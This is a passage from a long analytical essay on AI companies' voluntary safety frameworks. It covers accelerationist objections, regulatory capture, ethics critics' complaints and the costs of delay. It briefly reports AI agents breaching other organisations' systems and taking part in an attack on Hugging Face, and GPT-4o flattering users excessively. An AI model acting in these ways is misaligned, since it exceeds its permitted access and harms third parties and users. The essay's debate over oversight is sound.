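The dispute then depends on whether a framework cuts the risk by more than the figure in the last column. Leahy and Alfour put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, even the fifty-year delay would be worth it if it removed a sixteenth of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 could not justify even a six-month delay, because removing the entire risk would save only 80,000 lives on average.

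Andreessen puts the chance that AI will decide to kill humanity at close to nothing. He calls the idea a "category error" because AI is code that people own and control, and evolution has not given it a drive to survive. If he is right, a delay to prevent an AI takeover causes deaths without preventing any. The same is true of a framework that holds models back but tests for the wrong dangers, which Collman, on the other side of the debate, feared.

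The calculation is less favourable to frameworks when the danger is smaller than extinction. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted harm on the scale of thousands of deaths as a catastrophe. If each year of delay causes a million deaths, as in the same invented example, preventing an attack that would certainly have killed 10,000 people justifies a delay of less than four days. Advocates of long delays must therefore believe that the dangers are very large or doubt that delay would cause anything like a million deaths a year.

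There are reasons to doubt this argument. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and pointed out that AI could also end lives. The first objection is weaker than it looks, because medical researchers use the same general models as everyone else, so delaying a model delays it for them too. But new medicines also have to go through trials, so a six-month delay to a model may not delay a medicine by six months. And in August 2026 Amodei conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world, so the million lives a year are still a hope.

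Whether a delay is justified also depends on whose interests count. If future generations count, extinction is much worse than eight billion deaths, and a smaller risk of it would justify a delay. Someone who regards intelligent machines as worthy successors to humanity might require a larger risk, and better estimates of the risk would not resolve that disagreement.

Frameworks have rarely been shown to cause delays. The clearest case is OpenAI's hold on its largest training runs in the summer of 2026, which resulted from new security controls. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI had two reasons for the controls. One was the attack on Hugging Face, and the other was that its unreleased Astra model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework. The framework therefore contributed to a hold of some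 weeks, though the attack alone might have led to the same decision.

Nobody seems to have estimated how many lives or how much money were lost because of that hold. According to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises, the British government was trying to work out how much Britain would lose without access to the best American models, partly because the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's in June. Any figure it produces would be a first measure of the losses from delay, though from a delay that a government imposed.

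### Precaution without a limit

Andreessen thinks people who fear AI have no way to find out if they are wrong. He asks what testable hypothesis they hold, what would disprove it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. In his view, they mostly answer that nobody can prove the disaster won't happen. He thinks a rule based on that answer could justify almost any restriction, and he points to proposals for airstrikes on data centres.

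The manifesto broadens this into an attack on the Precautionary Principle, roughly the idea that people should not do something that might cause serious harm until they have good evidence that it is safe. Andreessen writes that the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. His main example is civilian nuclear power, and he thinks Western countries did enormous harm by giving it up.

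An if-then commitment answers Andreessen's questions fairly well, because it names in advance both the danger and the test that should reveal it. His objection applies much more strongly to the demand, made by a defender of the 2023 open letter, that developers pause until they have proved their models safe.

Companies have not always waited for evidence of danger before adding protections, however. An accelerationist could fairly say that Anthropic's level-3 protections show how precautions grow, since the company adopted them before it had such evidence and kept them when none appeared. The drawbacks were modest in this case, because Anthropic still released the model and the main harm was that some harmless questions were blocked.

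Andreessen also accepts one of the dangers the frameworks cover. In the essay, on the website of his firm, a16z, he agrees that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He sees no need for new laws, because making a biological weapon is already a crime. He wants the authorities to prevent such crimes where they can and prosecute the rest, and defenders to use AI in "biological defense" and cyberdefence.

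Prosecution is little help after an attack that kills millions, so his answer depends on prevention. Having a model refuse to guide a would-be poisoner is a form of prevention, and it requires no new law. The June essay's argument doesn't seem to count against that part of Anthropic's policy, unless it also kept useful models off the market.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, prefers to wait for harm before acting. The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur* quotes him telling a House committee that the agency would "address problems as they arise". Regulators who waited would less often act against harms that never appear. The policy works much better for false advertising, where the agency can order refunds, than for an epidemic.

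### Baptists and bootleggers

The accelerationists' most influential charge is regulatory capture. Andreessen takes his version from economists who studied Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers profited because it closed down their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks AI regulation has both kinds of supporter, and that the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software.

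In his account, the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the large banks shaped it to suit themselves, and they are now much larger. Their growth since then does not show that the law caused it, but he is right that sincere reformers can still produce bad results.

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged Anthropic's leaders to be sincere. This does little to settle the accelerationist objection, because Andreessen's theory allows for sincere people whose proposals help incumbents. The objection depends on whether the rules would keep competitors out.

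The accelerationist charge that safety frameworks protect large AI companies from start-ups makes sense only if a framework later becomes law, or if customers or investors come to insist on one. A voluntary framework binds only the company that wrote it, so if Anthropic pays for expensive tests and a start-up does not, the start-up gains an advantage.

Whether such a law would protect incumbents depends largely on its cost. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimated that testing would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost of training a next-generation model. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, at about $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work. Training the model might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies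 told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent.

These figures are a blogger's guesses, partly from people whose employers would bear the cost, and there seems to be no published study of what frameworks cost companies. But a fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies, which is a point in the accelerationists' favour. A cost of $25 million is 5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. It is less than 0.05 per cent for a company earning at an annual rate of $65 billion, as Anthropic was by the summer of 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Kahn cites.

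The usual remedy is to exempt small firms. California's publication requirement, for instance, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to 404 Media. That protects most start-ups, but any that want to compete at the frontier will eventually pass that threshold.

A revenue threshold does less for developers of open models than for small firms. A developer that publishes its weights cannot protect them from theft or stop users from removing the safeguards. If a legislature copied Anthropic's level-3 requirements into law, Anthropic could comply by continuing as before, while an open developer with an equally capable model might have to stop publishing it. The rule could be justified and still favour Anthropic's business model. This seems a better version of the capture argument than the one about the burden of paperwork on small firms.

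### Sacks against Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and argued that companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 14 October 2025).

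Clark's essay contains an answer to the charge. He wrote that companies were "growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand", and someone who believes this has a reason to warn people whether or not it helps his company. Albergotti thought Clark and Sacks disagreed about where the technology was going. Sacks saw gradual improvement in a competitive market, while Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself and then advance much faster.

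Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic, calling it "one of the good guys". He named Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as others that were trying to release AI safely. Hoffman said that his venture capital firm had invested in Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman for funding campaigns against President Trump. Musk added "Indeed". Hoffman had not included Musk's AI company in his list.

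Amodei published a statement on 21 October that praised the administration's AI Action Plan, quoted Vice President Vance with approval and said Anthropic shared the administration's goals. In response to the charge of regulatory capture, he said the company had supported California's bill only after the bill exempted all but the largest developers. Nolan adds that no other major AI company backed it. Both facts count against Sacks's charge. A company that wanted to burden start-ups with regulation would not insist on exempting them, and a law that favoured incumbents should have drawn support from more of them.

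404 Media criticized both sides. It thought many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that frightening talk about AI makes companies look powerful and helps them shape regulation. But it objected to hearing this from Sacks and Musk, who had influenced AI policy by working directly for the president.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is second-hand, and nobody has produced the original remark. Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which had fed opposition to new data centres.

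Amodei replied on X that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as delay and capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on companies, and that everything depends on what a given rule requires. He said Anthropic had tried to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones, with exemptions based on revenue or training spending. He accepted that AI concentrates economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, and said that rules should leave room for open models. He attributed the public's hostility to a "crisis of trust" that marketing would not fix.

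Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", where models would queue for approval as American drivers queue at state licensing offices. He added that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it too powerful to centralise.

Kahn took Amodei's side. He repeated computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI, and pointed out that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where entering the market can cost billions of dollars.

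The next month, Amodei gave his critics a better argument by asking for an exemption from competition law so that rival companies could coordinate a slower pace. At Georgetown University on 15 September, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such an exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said they were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion.

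The combination of an agreement to slow down and regulation alarmed him. Ordinarily, such an agreement would let outsiders catch up with the leading companies. If regulation also held back the outsiders, the leaders could slow down and stay in front, which is what a cartel would want. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. OpenAI's chief lobbyist undercut the request by saying that the companies were already discussing safety and didn't need a waiver to do so.

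Ferguson was describing what companies had asked for. A month earlier, he had been optimistic about the existing market. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. By then, most leading developers had published frameworks, and California had enacted its law almost a year earlier. These may have affected competition, but Ferguson, who was responsible for protecting it, had not noticed any damage.

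### How a company's promise becomes a law

Someone who objects only to state rules still has a reason to distrust voluntary ones, because they may not stay voluntary. Andreessen accepted that every social media platform needs some restrictions, but wrote that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it’s an inevitability". Once a platform has any system for removing terrible content, he argued, governments and activists demand that it remove more. He was writing about speech, but the same reasoning applies to a company that hires staff and develops tests and procedures for withholding a model.

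Nolan quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accusing safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. The state's rules can in practice become national ones because the largest AI companies are based there or sell there.

Accelerationists are right that voluntary frameworks can lead to regulation, as California's law shows. Karnofsky, Hubinger and Christiano all hoped in 2023 that company policies would have this effect, but they said so publicly, so it is odd to accuse them of trying to "sneak" regulation in. The fear of where this might end also has some basis, since Hubinger would have stopped progress towards AGI for fifty years if he could.

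Restrictions have escalated much less than Andreessen's theory predicts, though. Karnofsky observed that no government had come close to requiring a pause. The companies also loosened their own pause commitments after the first laws passed. The queue of models awaiting approval that Sacks describes would need a licensing system, which a duty to publish a safety policy does not create. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists outside audits and chips that report their location as what advocates would ask for next. He thinks these might add another 1 per cent to the cost of training.

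He also argues that modest rules can prevent severe ones. If an AI system helped terrorists make even a few people ill, he expects governments would overreact, as they did with aviation after the 11 September 2001 attacks. An accelerationist who agreed would have a selfish reason to want effective frameworks.

### Rivals abroad

Andreessen ends his essay with China, which he thinks wants to use AI to control its population. He calls Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI" and wants the West to develop AI as fast as it can. Ferguson warned in March 2026 that the American economy would be in "serious trouble" if the country fell behind (Vasant, 2026, *FTC chairman warns of 'serious trouble' if US doesn't dominate AI space*). Sacks said in August that China would not adopt the constraints Amodei wanted.

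Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some subjects, such as labelling AI-generated content. Those rules do not limit how capable a model may become, so Kahn answers only part of Sacks's point.

Alexander replied that safety rules would only slightly reduce the American lead over China. He estimated that in 2025 the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, a lead of one to two years. If safety rules added 2 per cent to the cost of training, an American company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could instead train one about 9.8 times larger. He also thought China was relying on using AI in factories and weapons, where rules about testing frontier models have little effect.

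Chip sales matter far more in his account. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China could reduce that to about twice as much. Sacks, who warned that safety rules would make America lose the race, had worked to loosen the controls on those sales, while Amodei wanted them tightened. This suggests that the race with China was not what divided the two men, though Sacks may still be right about safety rules.

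Alexander's percentages cover the cost of testing and paperwork, but not of pausing development. OpenAI's two-week pause would use up 2 to 4 per cent of a lead of one to two years, and a six-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of it. The argument about rivals is therefore weak against a framework that requires tests, but strong against one that might require a long halt. Anthropic reached roughly this conclusion about its American competitors when it dropped its pause commitment.

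Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, which warns about China as strongly as Andreessen does, argues that every month of lead matters for safety too, because the danger is greatest in a tight race. On that view, a country that is two years ahead can stop for six months when a model frightens its developers. Better security also helps to keep the lead, since a rival that steals a finished model's weights catches up at once, and nearly all the voluntary frameworks include commitments to protect weights.

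## What AI ethics critics say the frameworks leave out

AI ethics critics agree with accelerationists that large AI companies can profit from talk of catastrophe. Unlike accelerationists, they want the government to set binding rules on what companies are already doing.

AI ethics critics make three claims that people often confuse. They say that the frameworks omit present-day harms, and that attention to catastrophe draws effort away from those harms. Some safety researchers also called the frameworks a distraction in 2023, but they meant a distraction from halting AI development. Many ethics critics also hold that companies should not be the ones to define danger. A company could address the omissions by adding a chapter on discrimination, but it would then be deciding how much discrimination to tolerate, which these critics would object to even more.

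### Which harms the frameworks cover

Companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the version it describes.

| Framework | Main dangers covered | Persuasion and manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models, automated AI research | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | A category from 2023, removed in this version |
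| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, loss of control | Added in this version |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | No threshold |

Critics name very different harms. Jenna Burrell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023) lists racial bias in facial recognition, privacy violations in data collection and the exploitation of people who help to build AI systems. Oliver Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. His *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* points to such decisions about welfare payments and credit scores, workers in Kenya who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling toxic content for ChatGPT, and a Google data centre in Chile that could worsen the effects of drought. In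 DSA Tech Action's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), campaigners in New York added police surveillance, rising electricity bills and surveillance pricing.

None of the four frameworks sets a threshold for any of these harms. Google DeepMind does cover manipulation, which critics also worry about, but only where it could cause severe harm on a large scale, which is very different from a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking. The critics are right about the omission, at least for these four companies. Cohere and Nvidia, by contrast, do mention unlawful discrimination.

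OpenAI left these harms out by design. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a danger gets its own category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each wrongful rejection by a hiring tool would not meet the criteria for severity and suddenness, even if the total damage over ten years was enormous.

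Persuasion was one of the four original categories in OpenAI's framework. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored medium for persuasion and low for the other three. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the subject through rules for its models and customers, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. The old category had not stopped any releases, because a medium score was never high enough to do so. But it gave outsiders a rating they could compare across models, and it set a level at which OpenAI would have had to act.

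### Whether other policies fill the gap

Developers reply that a framework is only one of their policies. Anthropic said in 2023 that it addressed bias, misinformation and privacy in other work. All the large companies also have usage rules and test their models for harmful answers. These other policies work better for some harms than for others. Harm to young users is a useful example because OpenAI had policies on it and outsiders have since learned how well they worked.

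In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI had trained the model to direct people in distress towards help, but acknowledged that this training could become less reliable in long conversations, which is where a troubled teenager is most likely to need it. The company introduced parental controls the next month. In October it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release tests.

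OpenAI's other policies did cover the harm, but they had a serious gap, and the company made its largest improvements after a death and a lawsuit. Under a safety framework, the developer is supposed to write down how it will test for a harm and respond to it before anyone gets hurt.

If-then commitments could also cover everyday harms. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people excessively. The company admitted that it had not specifically tested for flattery, and it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. That promise is close to an if-then commitment, though it has no stated threshold, and it weakens the argument that such commitments suit only sudden disasters.

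### The case from safety engineering

Some critics care more about how companies assess dangers than about which dangers the frameworks list. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. According to the institute's *Press* page, she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction when she spoke to WIRED in November 2026, and pointed out that risk assessment is an established field with rigorous methods. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports that she worries that AI models could cause catastrophic failures in nuclear operations.

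An engineer assessing a control system for a nuclear plant has to state what the system is for and the conditions in which it will run before she can compare its risk with a limit that society has accepted. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety organisations were replacing such limits with weaker ones of their own, and using an arms race to justify it. Campos, who feared extinction, had made a similar comparison with nuclear power in 2023. Khlaaf thinks claims about extinction lack evidence, so the complaint that frameworks are poor engineering doesn't depend on how large one thinks the danger is.

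Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, give a formula from hazard analysis that helps to explain the complaint:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is how much damage something can do, exposure is how much contact people have with it, and vulnerability is how badly that contact would affect them. Frameworks mostly measure hazard, by testing what a model can do. Suppose a new model scores 10 for hazard but 1 for exposure, because only its developers use it. An older model scores 2 for hazard but 100 for exposure, because banks and hospitals rely on it. If vulnerability is the same, multiplying the scores gives the older model twenty times the risk, but a test of the two models' abilities would rank the new one as more dangerous.

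Exposure and vulnerability also depend on the people using a system. TechRadar's *Nothing has to be* reports that an American military targeting tool was involved in a 2026 strike on a school in Iran that killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A Pentagon investigation found that overreliance on AI tools was a factor. No capability threshold would have caught that, because part of the problem was how much people trusted the tool.

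The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the person asking is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put more of the defence elsewhere, for example in email filters. This works well for fraud but is less reassuring for a request to help make a pathogen, which has fewer innocent explanations, although companies that sell DNA can screen their orders. Kapoor does not dismiss large dangers. According to Mediafax, he thinks AI could give attackers a temporary advantage over cybersecurity specialists in the next few years, a danger that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all cover in their frameworks.

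Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender took a harder line in March 2023, when they and two co-authors responded to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media and the concentration of power rather than imaginary digital minds. They asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. In a later paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres urged researchers to build tools with defined jobs, which developers can test, because nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do everything.

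But developers have already built general systems, and hundreds of millions of people use them. Testing whether one can help with biological weapons is better than not testing it, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a full safety assessment. Khlaaf's argument is most useful against that kind of mistake. A hospital that bought a model because it had passed Anthropic's weapons tests would still not know whether the model could safely sort patients in an emergency ward.

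The incidents of summer 2026 gave the engineering argument some support. Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute blamed the companies' failure to use standard cybersecurity protocols. Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems through badly configured tests, an ordinary kind of error. TechRadar goes further, writing that investigations suggest the agents behaved exactly as intended. That claim is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. Better containment might have prevented the damage, but the lack of it does not explain why so many agents joined in.

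### How talk of catastrophe could crowd out other harms

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put together the distraction argument from interviews, editorials and blog posts. On this argument, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful and so attracts investment. It gives technology executives the leading part in policy debates, where they favour self-regulation. It lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and it turns legislators towards systems that do not exist yet. All of this would leave less effort for harms that AI is already causing. (Most of the researchers are philosophers, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction risk.)

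Burrell adds that people have a motive to warn about the future, because such warnings create urgency and nobody can disprove them yet. In 2023, Altman signed a 22-word statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. At about the same time, he suggested that European rules on subjects such as copyright and privacy might force OpenAI to leave Europe. The timing hints at a commercial motive, but many people with no product to protect signed the same statement. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Philip Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of AI, partly because most of their predictions have been wrong.

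In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp accept that long-term risks matter. But they object to longtermism, the view that people should base their decisions mainly on far-future effects, and to the calculation its supporters often use. Suppose a project would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average. If we also count ten trillion future people, it would save about ten million, and hardly any programme against wrongful benefit cuts could compete with it.

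Müller and Spielkamp reply that the probabilities are personal opinions collected in surveys, unlike the odds of a coin toss. They also hold that no number, however large, can outweigh a person's basic rights. They think such calculations favour dangers with simple, direct causes. Violations of human rights, for example, could weaken democracies until countries can no longer cooperate against any large threat, but that path is hard to model, so it gets less attention. Müller and Spielkamp concede that researchers have yet to show how common this bias is.

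These are serious objections to how some philanthropists choose what to fund, but they apply less to safety frameworks. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths, and people can want to prevent an epidemic without taking future generations into account.

Müller and Spielkamp also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for a company because it never reduces profits. Either AI stays under control and the business continues, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. Anthropic's pause commitment is a counterexample, since the company could have lost years of work by keeping it. But Anthropic dropped the commitment as the thresholds came closer, and a critic could fairly say that companies take catastrophic risk seriously only until doing so becomes expensive.

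### What experiments on public concern found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. If the warnings have that effect, people who read them should have been less concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

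In the experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which was much higher to begin with. The experiments were large enough to detect a sizeable effect. They averaged 3,600 participants each, and even if the researchers had split them into four groups of 900, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would have been only about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary.

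In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". An experiment with headlines can't show that much, because it measures what people think soon after reading, and years of news coverage might affect them differently.

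Other evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see how the danger relates to their own lives. They found that concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

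### Where lawmakers and funders put their effort

Even a perfect experiment on public concern would not settle whether a focus on catastrophe takes attention from other harms, because lawmakers and funders have limited time and money to divide. A person can worry about biased software and a pandemic on the same afternoon, but a committee that spends eight of its ten hearing days on catastrophe has only two left for everything else, even if voters care about bias as much as ever. Legislators also respond to whoever has the money and contacts to reach them.

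Critics usually cite the British summit of November 2023 as their example. Marsh argued that catastrophic risks already had well-funded organisations and plenty of press coverage, and that a government should have used its influence to help people who had neither. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk were about catastrophic risks, and the fourth was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing international processes and national laws were the best way to deal with bias and misinformation. Marsh also feared that testing models only for frontier dangers would replace wider audits that cover working conditions, data collection and environmental damage.

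He compared the €113 million that technology companies spent in one year on lobbying the European Union with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds spends on advocacy about AI and rights. Companies lobby on many subjects and would do so even if nobody feared extinction, so the gap is evidence of an imbalance of power but not of its cause. Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. Ethics work has attracted large sums too, including more than $200 million that ten American philanthropies promised in November 2023 for work on present-day harms, although they gave no timetable.

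Swoboda and colleagues rely on a forum study from late 2023 that looked for signs that interest in extinction was a distraction in five areas: government policy, internet searches, critics' social media followings, funding, and the history of environmentalism. Interest in extinction had surged that spring, so a strong distraction effect should have been visible by autumn. The study's writer worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp.

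He found little sign of one. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making large grants to ethics organisations, and prominent critics gained followers at least as fast as before. He estimated that when search interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, search interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He found the history of environmentalism inconclusive. He cited Santosh Harish's view that rich countries had got air pollution under control before they turned to climate change, but noted that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

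He called each kind of evidence weak, and it covers only a few months. More data of the same kind would not show whether talk of extinction was a distraction, because interest in every aspect of AI rose in 2023. If interest in biased software doubled but would have tripled without the talk of extinction, that talk was a distraction even though interest rose.

Swoboda and colleagues also found the distraction argument largely unsupported. They saw no evidence that fear of extinction had caused the investment boom, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the fear and the boom. On legislation, they cited California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. That example became less clear in September 2025, when Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. But two weeks later he signed a law requiring safeguards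 for children who use companion chatbots, so California's legislators were evidently able to address both subjects.

Critics got a better example from New York City in October 2026. The speaker of the City Council called a rare hearing of the whole council after AI company leaders and a researcher warned of extinction, and she invited the heads of the largest AI companies. New York City DSA objected in *Listen to New Yorkers, Not Billionaires* (2026) that the council already had bills that would protect people from harms they were suffering now, while the new bills were vague. The warnings do seem to have set the agenda. But campaigners used the same hearing to collect testimony about facial recognition and electricity bills, and nobody knows whether the older legislation would have moved faster without the hearing.

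Researchers' attention is limited too. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told an audience of researchers that they were worrying too much about AGI. When someone objected that the audience already knew about immediate risks such as chatbot addiction, she answered, "I don't really see these discussions." Researchers could test her claim by counting papers, grants and committee hours over several years, and comparing places where catastrophe dominated the debate with places where it did not.

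The forum study eventually concludes that the argument over distraction is unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would also agree on how much attention it deserved. That is plausible for people who rank harms by size. But Müller and Spielkamp object to ranking them that way, so better estimates alone would not persuade them.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

Critics would object to companies defining danger even if the focus on catastrophe distracted nobody. Jecker and colleagues call this a conflict of interest, because a company that profits from AI may unintentionally misjudge its dangers, much as a doctor who owns shares in a drug company might. They add that most large technology companies are in rich Western countries. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found none from Africa or South America. Yet AI systems are especially likely to discriminate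 in countries their developers do not know well.

The mayor of New York, Zohran Mamdani, made the political version of this argument on 19 October 2026 at the People's AI Assembly, which AI Now helped to organise. According to TechRadar, he complained that people talk as if "the only people who can regulate" AI were its developers. He thought companies wanted to avoid accountability without endangering their valuations before going public. A week later, a staff member at one of the event's organisers made a similar argument about a proposed climate pledge for AI that would let signatories choose their own steps. "We can't trust them to grade their own homework," she said, according to the AI Now Institute.

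Longer frameworks would not answer this. If OpenAI added a threshold for unlawful discrimination, it would have to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference in error rates to allow. It might also have to choose between applying the same rule to every applicant and giving every group the same chance of success, since the two can conflict. Legislatures and courts have argued over such questions for decades. People disagree less about biological weapons, because almost everyone wants to prevent an attack, but somebody still has to decide what chance of one is acceptable.

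Critics have proposed several ways to involve other people. AlgorithmWatch is developing assessments of how a system affects fundamental rights, with contributions from a wide range of people. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, points out that OpenAI itself has called for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. Daly thinks teachers should have a say about AI in their classrooms, and residents about data centres near their homes.

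An assembly would be slow, however, and could not keep up with Anthropic's revisions to its framework. Its members would also need experts to explain the technology, and many of those experts work for the companies. One solution could be to divide the work as nuclear regulation does, where the regulator sets the acceptable risk and engineers work out how to stay below it. Developers would keep control of the tests, which change often and depend most on their knowledge. A public body would decide how much risk developers may impose, because knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority over how much danger other people should have to accept.

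## What government officials expect voluntary frameworks to do

Many AI ethics critics want a public body to decide how much danger is acceptable, and government officials could create one. So far, officials have relied heavily on companies' own promises, but for different purposes. The Biden administration described the promises as a bridge to future laws. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union used them as a template for law. The Trump administration mostly treats them as a substitute for law.

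A voluntary framework can do well in one of these roles and badly in another. For example, a company might keep a strict framework for two years and then loosen it. The framework would have been a good bridge to legislation if a law took over in the second year, but officials who were counting on it instead of a law would have lost their only protection.

### A bridge until law arrives

The White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and eight more, including Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and Cohere, joined in September. Officials called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

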